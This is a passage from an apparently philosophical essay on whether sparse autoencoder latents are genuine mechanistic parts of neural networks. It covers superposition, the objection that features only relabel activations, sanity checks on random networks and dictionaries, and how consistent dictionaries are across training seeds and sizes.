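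One of his examples is area MT of the visual cortex, which neuroscientists long described as a motion area. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth, and the area's map of depth cuts across its map of motion. Dividing the area more finely would not separate the two functions, because the same cells perform both. Another example is a study by Canolty and colleagues, who recorded from a group of cells in the motor cortex of monkeys while the monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an implanted electrode. The same cells contributed to both tasks, but the timing of their firing relative to a background electrical rhythm followed a different, repeatable pattern in each. So a neuroscientist can assign two functions to one group of cells and tell the functions apart by the cells' pattern of activity.

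This resembles what interpretability researchers say about directions, but the comparison is imperfect because the monkeys did one task at a time, whereas a network layer can represent several things in a single activation vector. Burnston's argument also supports contextual descriptions of neurons, so it doesn't by itself give us a reason to replace them. In the earlier example with three neurons, dogs produce (1, 1, 0), cars (0, 1, 1) and cheese (1, 0, 1). The first neuron has a definite function within each context. It signals a dog if the picture shows either a dog or a car, and cheese if the picture shows either a car or cheese.

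A contextualist must still explain how the system keeps track of the context. Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, accepts this, and says that context-sensitive systems can be explained mechanistically as long as researchers can discover how they recognize a context and reorganize accordingly. In the three-neuron example, the context is what the other two neurons are doing. A later neuron can take it into account by adding the first two activations and subtracting the third, and this sum is the dog direction. So if later neurons compute such sums, an explanation of how the first neuron's function depends on context will again involve directions.

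Directions would also be simpler to work with than neurons. In a layer with thousands of features, describing one neuron contextually could require a very long list of contexts, while a direction is supposed to have the same function in all of them. This is a return to what Burnston calls atomism, with directions instead of neurons as the parts. It works only if a direction's function stays the same whatever else is active.

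### Parts that cannot move separately

Even Ylikoski's generous view of localization requires components that researchers can study separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that sparse autoencoders let researchers analyze a network's components in isolation. If a layer has more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, which limits how far researchers can isolate them.

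The three directions in the plane from the earlier example, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, show the problem. Call *x* · *d*ᵢ the readout of direction *i*. It is the total that a later neuron would receive if its weights were *d*ᵢ. Since the directions sum to zero, so do the readouts:

*x* · *d*₁ + *x* · *d*₂ + *x* · *d*₃ = *x* · (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) = 0

Adding one unit of *d*₁ to the activation vector raises the first readout by 1 and lowers each of the others by a half, because *d*₁ · *d*₂ = *d*₁ · *d*₃ = −1/2. Adding the vector (1, 1/√3) raises the first readout by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but lowers the third by 1. No edit changes only one readout. In a layer with 512 dimensions and 4,096 directions, we can choose at most 512 readouts freely, and these determine the remaining 3,584.

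Parts of ordinary mechanisms also affect one another, but through separate events. When sodium enters a nerve cell, the voltage rises, which opens potassium channels. An experimenter can block those channels and still let the sodium in. No comparable intervention can stop the second readout from falling when we add *d*₁, because the fall is the same edit measured along another direction. Since *d*₁ = −*d*₂ − *d*₃, adding *d*₁ is the same as removing one unit each of *d*₂ and *d*₃. Similarly, if we divided a neuron into its left two-thirds and its right two-thirds, any change to the middle would be a change to both.

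This also makes it difficult to appeal to near-decomposability, because Simon's criterion compares how strongly components interact and so assumes that we already have distinct components. Overlap between directions describes how we have drawn the parts, not how one part acts on another, so weak overlap is not the same as weak interaction.

A defender of superposition could answer that the parts are the features' strengths, not the readouts. The activation vector is *x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃, and in this equation *a*₁ can change while *a*₂ and *a*₃ stay the same. But the later layers receive only *x*. If all three strengths rise by the same amount, *x* does not change and neither does anything after it. The strengths are separate facts about the network only if something else in it distinguishes them, for example if earlier neurons compute them separately before writing them into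 the same two dimensions.

### How far sparsity helps

The better reply is that few features are active at once and later neurons output zero when their weighted input is small or negative. Suppose three later neurons have weight vectors *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ and apply ReLU. The table shows their outputs before and after we add one unit of *d*₁.

| Active beforehand | Outputs before | Outputs after |
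|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Feature 1, at strength 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Feature 2, at strength 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

In the first two rows, the edit affects only the first neuron, because the other readouts fall below zero and ReLU sets them to zero. In the last row, the first neuron's output rises by only half a unit, and the second's falls by the same amount. So these directions behave as separate parts as long as their features do not occur together.

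More dimensions make the overlaps smaller. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the number of directions that fit in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*, even if we cap the overlap between any two at some small value ε. The number grows roughly like *e* raised to a multiple of ε²*n*, so a stricter cap leaves room for far fewer directions.

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) is at least about 0.04. If ten features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with an inactive direction have random signs, they disturb its readout by roughly √10 × 0.04 ≈ 0.13. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 will seldom respond to this by mistake. With a thousand active features, the disturbance is about 1.3, which is larger than the signal from a feature that is present. Features are therefore separate only to a degree, which depends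 on the inputs as well as the directions.

Average sparsity also does not fully support the reply, because a layer may use only a small fraction of its features on each token while some pairs of features nearly always activate together. For example, the bridge latent was active with several related latents on the word "Bridge". We may be able to treat the bridge latent and the Arabic latent as separate parts because they are rarely active together, but this helps much less with latents for related things, which are often the ones researchers most want to tell apart.

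Strong steering disturbs other features even when the features are rarely active together. In the plane, if feature 2 is active at strength 1 and we add ten units of *d*₁, the second readout falls from 1 to −4 and the second neuron shuts off. With typical overlaps of 0.04, adding ten units shifts each of the thousands of other readouts by about 0.4. Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum may therefore change many other directions enough to matter, so the result may not show what that one direction does.

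### What each position requires

Someone with a strict view of location can count neurons as parts, but nothing within the residual stream. They would have to treat the stream as one component that carries many contents, and a dictionary of its directions as a functional model in Weiskopf's sense. Such a model could still provide explanations, possibly mechanistic ones. Anderson argues in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* that Craver's account of explaining systems by their parts is too narrow to cover all good mechanistic explanations in neuroscience.

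If we require instead that parts can always vary independently, a layer with 512 dimensions has at most 512 parts at a time. Superposed features then can't all be parts, even if the superposition hypothesis is true and a sparse autoencoder finds every feature. The requirement also doesn't determine which 512 directions are the parts. In the residual stream, any set of 512 directions meets it as long as none is a weighted sum of the others.

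The most promising case for treating sparse autoencoder features as parts requires only that directions be separable under normal operation. This position fits Burnston's contextualism, but its defenders have to say which inputs count as normal. They also have to accept that a direction could be a part on ordinary text but not on text written to combine features that rarely occur together. In practice, they should measure how often latents are active together and keep their interventions within the range the network normally uses.

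Williams and colleagues question whether a network has to have one true decomposition. They think we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, neurons and directions could both be legitimate parts. But someone who accepts this view cannot say that sparse autoencoders have found the network's real units, only that latents work better than neurons for certain purposes.

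Silberstein would probably object that this flexibility makes the dispute verbal. According to Burnston, he thinks mechanists who weaken localization enough to fit complex systems are only restating his view in their own language. Burnston replies that the two sides should still differ about how research ought to proceed. For directions, the difference is fairly concrete. If they are parts, the effect of strengthening two together should usually be close to what their separate effects would predict, or differ from it in a way that a known interaction between them explains. If researchers have to measure nearly every combination afresh, they face the same problem as Lewontin's geneticist with linked genes, and calling the directions parts has not made the network easier to explain.

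## The objection that features only relabel a distributed system

Even if a direction can be part of a network, sparse autoencoders may find the wrong directions. A common objection is that their latents only relabel a distributed system, so researchers get names for patterns in the activations but learn nothing about how the network works. The argument has four premises.

1. The same activations have many descriptions that keep all their information.
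2. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild activations from a few latents, not to match what the network does with those activations.
3. Its latents may therefore reflect the data or the dictionary instead of the network's computation.
4. A new description that adds nothing about how a system works is a relabelling.

Premise 3 is only that latents *may* reflect something else, so the argument can't prove that any particular dictionary is a relabelling. It does imply that a good fit is not enough to show that latents are parts of the network. How much more evidence we need depends on how often latents do reflect something else.

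### Rotating a layer

Suppose two neurons have the values (5, 10), no non-linearity acts on them, and a neuron in the next layer has weights (2, 1). Its total is 2 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 20. Rotating the plane by about 53 degrees turns any pair (*a*, *b*) into (0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*). The values become (11, 2) and the weights become (2, −1), so the total is 2 × 11 − 1 × 2, which is still 20.

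This works in any number of dimensions. If one layer computes *h* = *Wx* and the next computes *y* = *Vh*, then for any rotation *R*

*y* = (*VR*ᵀ)(*RW*)*x*

because *R*ᵀ is the reverse rotation and cancels *R*. A network with weights *RW* and *VR*ᵀ gives the same output for every input, although its activations are different. Specifying a rotation in 512 dimensions takes 130,816 numbers, so there is an enormous range of equally complete descriptions, and the network's behavior gives us no reason to choose one over another.

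ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Rotating (5, −10) before applying ReLU, for example, can make both numbers negative. ReLU then sets both to zero, so no weights in the next layer could recover the 5. The only changes of coordinates that have the same effect before or after ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. We can still describe the layer's values in rotated coordinates, but we have to use the neurons to describe what ReLU does to them.

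Premise 1 is therefore true of the residual stream but needs qualifying for layers of neurons. It also doesn't make latents arbitrary, because very few rotations would let us describe each activation vector with a handful of numbers. Moreover, a sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, so it loses some information. The objection depends mainly on premises 2 and 3.

### Fifty attributes or a thousand animals

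A thought experiment from online discussions of sparse autoencoders shows how premise 3 could be true. In it, a network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and produce about fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw the animal. They apply the same geometric procedures to every animal and have none specific to giraffes.

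A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers, using requests for a thousand different animals, will probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". Suppose an animal's fifty attributes have directions at right angles and are all active at strength 1. If the code uses a latent for each attribute, their strengths sum to 50. A single latent for the animal needs a strength of only √50, or about 7.1, so the sparsity penalty strongly favours it if the dictionary has room. A larger dictionary might also include "fat giraffe".

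These latents would describe the data accurately but would be misleading about the mechanism. If someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network could draw a unicorn, even if it had never seen one in training. We would not expect this from a network that worked with a list of animals. Steering might not reveal the mistake. Strengthening the "giraffe" latent pushes all fifty attributes towards a giraffe's, so the drawing looks more like a giraffe, just as it would if the latent were a real part. A better test would be to change only the proposed tail-length direction and see whether every animal's tail changes.

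Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks, but only a few at a time. Tail length is irrelevant to most text, so the direction for it would usually be inactive, even if all fifty attributes are active whenever the model describes an animal. The dictionary also has to cover every other task, and fifty latents for attributes take up less room in it than a thousand for animals.

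This reply is reasonable, but it becomes weaker as dictionaries grow. We can't tell from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary alone whether its eleven latents for San Francisco correspond to distinctions that Claude uses or are the equivalent of "fat giraffe".

### Features of the activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes two kinds of feature. Features of the activations help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, and we could look for them by finding the shortest description of those activations. Features of the model are the ones its computations use. We could look for these by finding the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. The essay claims that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the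 activations.

One of its examples is a network that receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated. If the pairs in the data always lie on a complicated curve, the activations will contain that curve too. An autoencoder could learn a latent for each segment of the curve, even though the network doesn't use the relationship between the two numbers.

Another example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate *x*². The problem also appears in a smaller version, where three neurons compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2), and the next layer adds their outputs with weights 1, 2 and 2.

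| *x* | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

If these are the only inputs, an autoencoder with three latents gets the lowest sparsity penalty by pointing one latent along each activation vector. Each latent would have a perfect description, such as "the input is 3". But the output depends only on activity along the direction (1, 2, 2), whose overlaps with the latents are 0.33, 0.60 and 0.80. We can find this direction only from the next layer's weights or from how the output responds to small changes in the neurons, not from the three activation vectors.

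In this network, anyone can read the direction off the weights. The essay also considers a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each, so the functions have to share neurons. The few directions that matter then overlap with many that don't. An autoencoder trained on this layer could return latents that seem to make sense individually but interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

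The essay's critics point out that the wrong level of description can still be useful. If a network uses "red" and "square" separately but the dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle", we still learn that the network represents colours and shapes, and we could work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of the two latents. In the discussion below the essay, a defender replies that the same is true of neurons. They describe the activations without any reconstruction error, and every direction the network uses is a weighted sum of them. Decomposition means working out which sums the network uses, so a method that leaves this for later has not decomposed the network.

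I think this answer is right about what counts as a part, but it understates how much easier latents are to work with. Combining two latents that both concern red things is much simpler than finding the right combination of thousands of polysemantic neurons. Latents could therefore be a good place to start looking for parts without being parts themselves.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some hopes for the method depend on the strong feature hypothesis, a much more ambitious claim that everything a network computes can be described in terms of directions, and that a person can understand each direction by itself. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Few researchers defend the hypothesis outright, but it seems to underlie plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

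The hypothesis has trouble with concepts that have no obvious smallest unit. "Dog" could be one feature, or a combination of features for breeds. A larger dictionary might also list combinations of features even though the network uses those features separately, and we would learn less from this longer list about how the network works.

A part may also have no meaning in terms of the network's inputs or outputs. Programs that repeat an operation often use a variable to count the repetitions. This counter has a precise task, but we would struggle to identify it from the inputs that make it high. If a network contains similar variables, researchers who judge latents by the texts that activate them could discard real parts as uninterpretable.

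The most basic criticism is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because that move came out ahead in a search through thousands of continuations. The program must record its choice at some point, but it may have no component that represents the reason for that choice. Language models may not search this way, but the example shows that a complete list of a system's explicit representations can leave out much of what explains its behavior.

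Researchers therefore can't treat a growing dictionary as steady progress towards a full explanation, though none of this is evidence against the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If latents mostly reflect the data, a sparse autoencoder should also find convincing ones in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

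- the normal trained model
- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- a similar version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and the corresponding weights at the output
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise for each token, so that the same word had a different vector every time

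They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a description, they gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones where the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomized models.

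Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language. If the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero, then a random weight matrix *W* turns them into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse code. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

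The result is damaging for anyone who treats a high description score as evidence of a learned part, but there are several reasons not to read more into it. The score measures whether a description predicts a latent's activity, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of its activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

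*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

which is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 for a latent that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later latents are more abstract. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy too, so a high value is not enough by itself. But only the trained models combined high entropy with good descriptions.

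Some experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues' description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In Heap and colleagues' own results, the randomized versions of small models scored relatively low. Another group had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues think chess may differ from language because useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are.

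Researchers also dispute what a random network shows. Such a network still transforms its inputs, and an autoencoder might describe that simple transformation correctly. The latents would then accurately describe a network that does nothing interesting. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and say they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points and checked which latents reappeared. A large share reappeared almost every time with the trained GPT-2, but that share collapsed with a randomly initialized one, even though automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. So training changes the activations in a way that makes many latents reproducible. Premise 3 could still hold for an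 individual latent, because a pattern in the data could survive in a trained network and reappear in every autoencoder without the network using it.

### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomized the dictionary instead. In one version, they fixed every latent's direction at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In a looser version, each direction could move during training, but its overlap with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

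The looser version did almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. With one design, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary autoencoder. With another, its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did as well or better on a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

However, these directions were much less random than they sound. A direction of length 1 can keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have an overlap of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so each latent could move a long way towards a useful direction.

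The completely fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary latents. But they matched ordinary latents, at 0.70, on a test of how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance, so finding one that does is weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated a part of the network.

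Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This is a hard test because the number of active features equaled 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for a typical autoencoder in their Gemma experiments. It still shows that a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a judgment on the method.

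### Short descriptions and faithful ones

The main reply to the relabelling objection is that a sparse description can fail. Any set of activations can be rotated, but most sets of vectors can't be described accurately using only a few directions at a time. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, reconstruction was often far worse for the noise control than for the other versions. A good sparse code therefore provides information about the activations that a rotation cannot.

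Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring this by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the activations. If a dictionary has *D* latents, *k* of them are active, and each strength takes *B* bits, the length is at most about

*k*(*B* + log₂ *D*)

because we have to say which latents are active and how strongly. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

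The measure also penalizes extremely large dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active for each text, but naming it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. That is still longer than the autoencoder's description, but by much less.

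The comparison with raw activations is also less impressive than it looks, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. By a standard result in information theory, even 768 unrelated, normally distributed numbers need only about 1,470 bits if we accept an error of 7% of their variance. The autoencoder's 1,405 bits is an upper limit, so its advantage could be larger, but these figures don't show that it has one.

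Minimizing description length can discourage some unnecessary latents. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, encoding which are active takes about 0.94 bits per input, and adding a third latent for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the extra latent lowers it from 0.94 to 0.69. Sparsity alone would favour the extra latent in both cases.

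But this decision depends only on how often A and B occur together, not on whether the network treats the combination as a unit. The shortest description of the activations is what the Apollo Research essay means by features of the activations. In their own demonstration, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, and the shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Strokes are sensible units of handwriting, but the experiment did not involve a separate network whose mechanism the latents could explain.

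To answer the objection, a description must also match how the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states also match the network's activations at each layer. A program that looks up the squares of 1, 2 and 3 in a table would be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the three-neuron network.

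Even this stricter standard can't identify parts by itself. A copy of the network with its neurons in a different order matches every layer perfectly once we undo the reordering, but it explains nothing. An explanation has to be faithful to the network and shorter than it. Errors can also occur between layers. A toy example in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input, can diverge from the real mechanism even though they have to match the network's state at every step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure, in which transcoders that span several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behavior.

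Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that every method of this type relies on theory, as a sparse autoencoder does in its assumptions about directions and sparsity. That reliance doesn't make the results mere labels, since every scientific instrument relies on some theory.

### Which premises survive

Premise 1 is true wherever the network is linear, but it gives the objection little support because most of the alternative descriptions are not sparse. Premise 2 is true of standard sparse autoencoders by design. Researchers can weaken it by training on more than one layer or on the network's output, but the transcoder examples show that this doesn't remove the problem.

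Premise 3 is still a reason to be cautious about individual latents, because good reconstruction, a convincing description and a close match with a concept can all occur when the network or the dictionary is largely random. But it is a poor theory of all latents, because it doesn't explain why latents in trained networks become more abstract in later layers or reappear much more often than those in random networks. The method clearly detects structure that training leaves in the activations.

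Premise 4 is a definition, and a good dictionary does not fully fit it, because learning that activations have a sparse structure tells us more than new names for them would. But this is knowledge about the network's states, and to explain how the network works we also need to know what it does with them. Harden and Young were in a similar position with hexosediphosphate, a real compound whose role in fermentation became clear only when other researchers found out what cells did with it.

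## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same directions

If latents are parts of a network, they should not depend on which dictionary a researcher trains. Researchers can check this by training several sparse autoencoders on the same network and comparing their latents. The comparison bears on two of Craver's criteria for a real part, robustness (researchers can detect it in several ways) and stability (its properties hold across a range of conditions). Franklin-Hall's objection that instruments do not detect parts as such is weaker here, because a dictionary already lists proposed parts.

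### Matching one dictionary to another

A dictionary's latents are in no particular order, so latent 7 in one may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. To find counterparts, researchers compare directions by cosine similarity:

cos(*d*, *d*′) = *d* · *d*′ / (‖*d*‖ ‖*d*′‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their dot product. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the total similarity. Researchers often count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so such a pair would almost never arise by chance. But the two directions can still differ a lot. At a similarity of 0.7, 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other (0.7² = 0.49).

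Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this method to two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M. Both autoencoders were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They called a latent shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction were both matched to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

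Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Each run therefore seems to miss some interpretable latents that another run finds.

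Agreement can also be misleading. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team that all of these dictionaries had started from the same random seed. Some of the agreement probably came from the shared seed rather than from the network.

### Why some dictionaries agree more than others

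Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic and that researchers can get consistent dictionaries by choosing the design and settings well. They report a figure of 0.80 for Pythia-160M, which is hard to compare with the others for the reasons shown in the table.

| Study | Network | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share with the same partner, and a similarity of at least 0.7, for both encoder and decoder | 42% |
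| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that another run has any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity of matched pairs, with no threshold | 0.80 |

The two higher figures come from smaller dictionaries and more lenient measures, and Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the most agreement. The same method could therefore produce all of these results. Agreement also depends on how common a latent is. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common ones had 0.96. Dictionaries therefore agree least on the latents that researchers would use to find rare but dangerous behavior.

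Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose that in each of two dictionaries, no two different codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same activation vector. If the data are varied enough and both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly with *k* active latents, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Real autoencoders don't rebuild activations exactly, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, but it does suggest that dictionaries may differ when the condition fails. The condition must fail once *k* exceeds *d*/2, where *d* is the dimension of the activations, because two codes with *k* active latents each can differ in up to 2*k* places, and any *d* + 1 directions in *d* dimensions have some weighted combination that cancels to zero.

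In practice, agreement starts to fall well before that limit. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80 in a layer with 768 dimensions, the share of latents that almost never reappeared rose from 5% to 12%.

Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 latents on it. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can approximate the same feature well, and each run learns a different selection of them.

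Agreement also doesn't prove that the directions are right. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the latents in dictionaries of the original ReLU design reappeared in almost every run, compared with 52% for TopK dictionaries. But the ReLU dictionaries explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%. Autoencoders that differ only in their seed have the same data, loss and design, so they can all make the same mistake.

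The usual measures of quality do not reveal the problem either, because two dictionaries can score about equally well on them and have almost entirely different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as one trained on 500 million at preserving the model's predictions, and about as well at providing a single latent that identifies a given concept. But only 2% of its latents strictly matched those of the larger run, compared with 29% for a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens.

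### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also choose how many latents a dictionary has, and the number affects what they find. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode plain text.

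In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary of some size might still give the network's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). They developed separate techniques to test for completeness and atomicity.

SAE stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding a latent to it from a larger dictionary. This is possible because a dictionary's reconstruction is a sum of its latents' contributions. If the smaller dictionary lacked what the latent represents, the reconstruction error should fall. If it already had an equivalent latent, the same contribution is counted twice and the error should rise. Suppose the activation vector is a direction *d* of length 1 and the smaller dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. Adding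 a copy of the same latent gives 2*d*, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

Leask and colleagues applied this to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two from Gemma Scope. In GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to improve reconstruction if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. They call such latents novel. Adding a latent with a closer counterpart tended to make reconstruction worse, so they replaced the counterpart instead. By adding the novel latents and then making these replacements, they could turn a dictionary step by step into the next larger one, and on average both kinds of change improved reconstruction.

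The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 latents, of which 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary left some things out, rather than just describing the same things more coarsely.

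Stitching also revealed latents in larger dictionaries that resembled several latents in a smaller one, the way a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To examine such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on another dictionary's directions instead of a network's activations. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

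To test whether such breakdowns were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic.

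I doubt that this matters as much for mechanists as the word "canonical" suggests. A sodium channel consists of smaller molecules and is still a part of the neuron. The more important question is whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a unit or to "scientist" and "Germany" separately. The same question was open for the fourth direction in the plane. A meta-SAE cannot answer it, because it uses no information from the later layers. The meta-latents also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The incompleteness is more serious, because an explanation can fail if it omits a part that contributes to the network's behavior.

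### Latents that miss their own examples

Comparing a dictionary with linear probes is a more independent check than retraining it with a new seed, because probes do not assume sparsity. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as words that do or do not start with S. *A is for Absorption* reports that for each letter of the alphabet, one latent, or at most a few, in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a direction clearly more similar to the probe's than all the others. The two methods therefore gave much the same directions.

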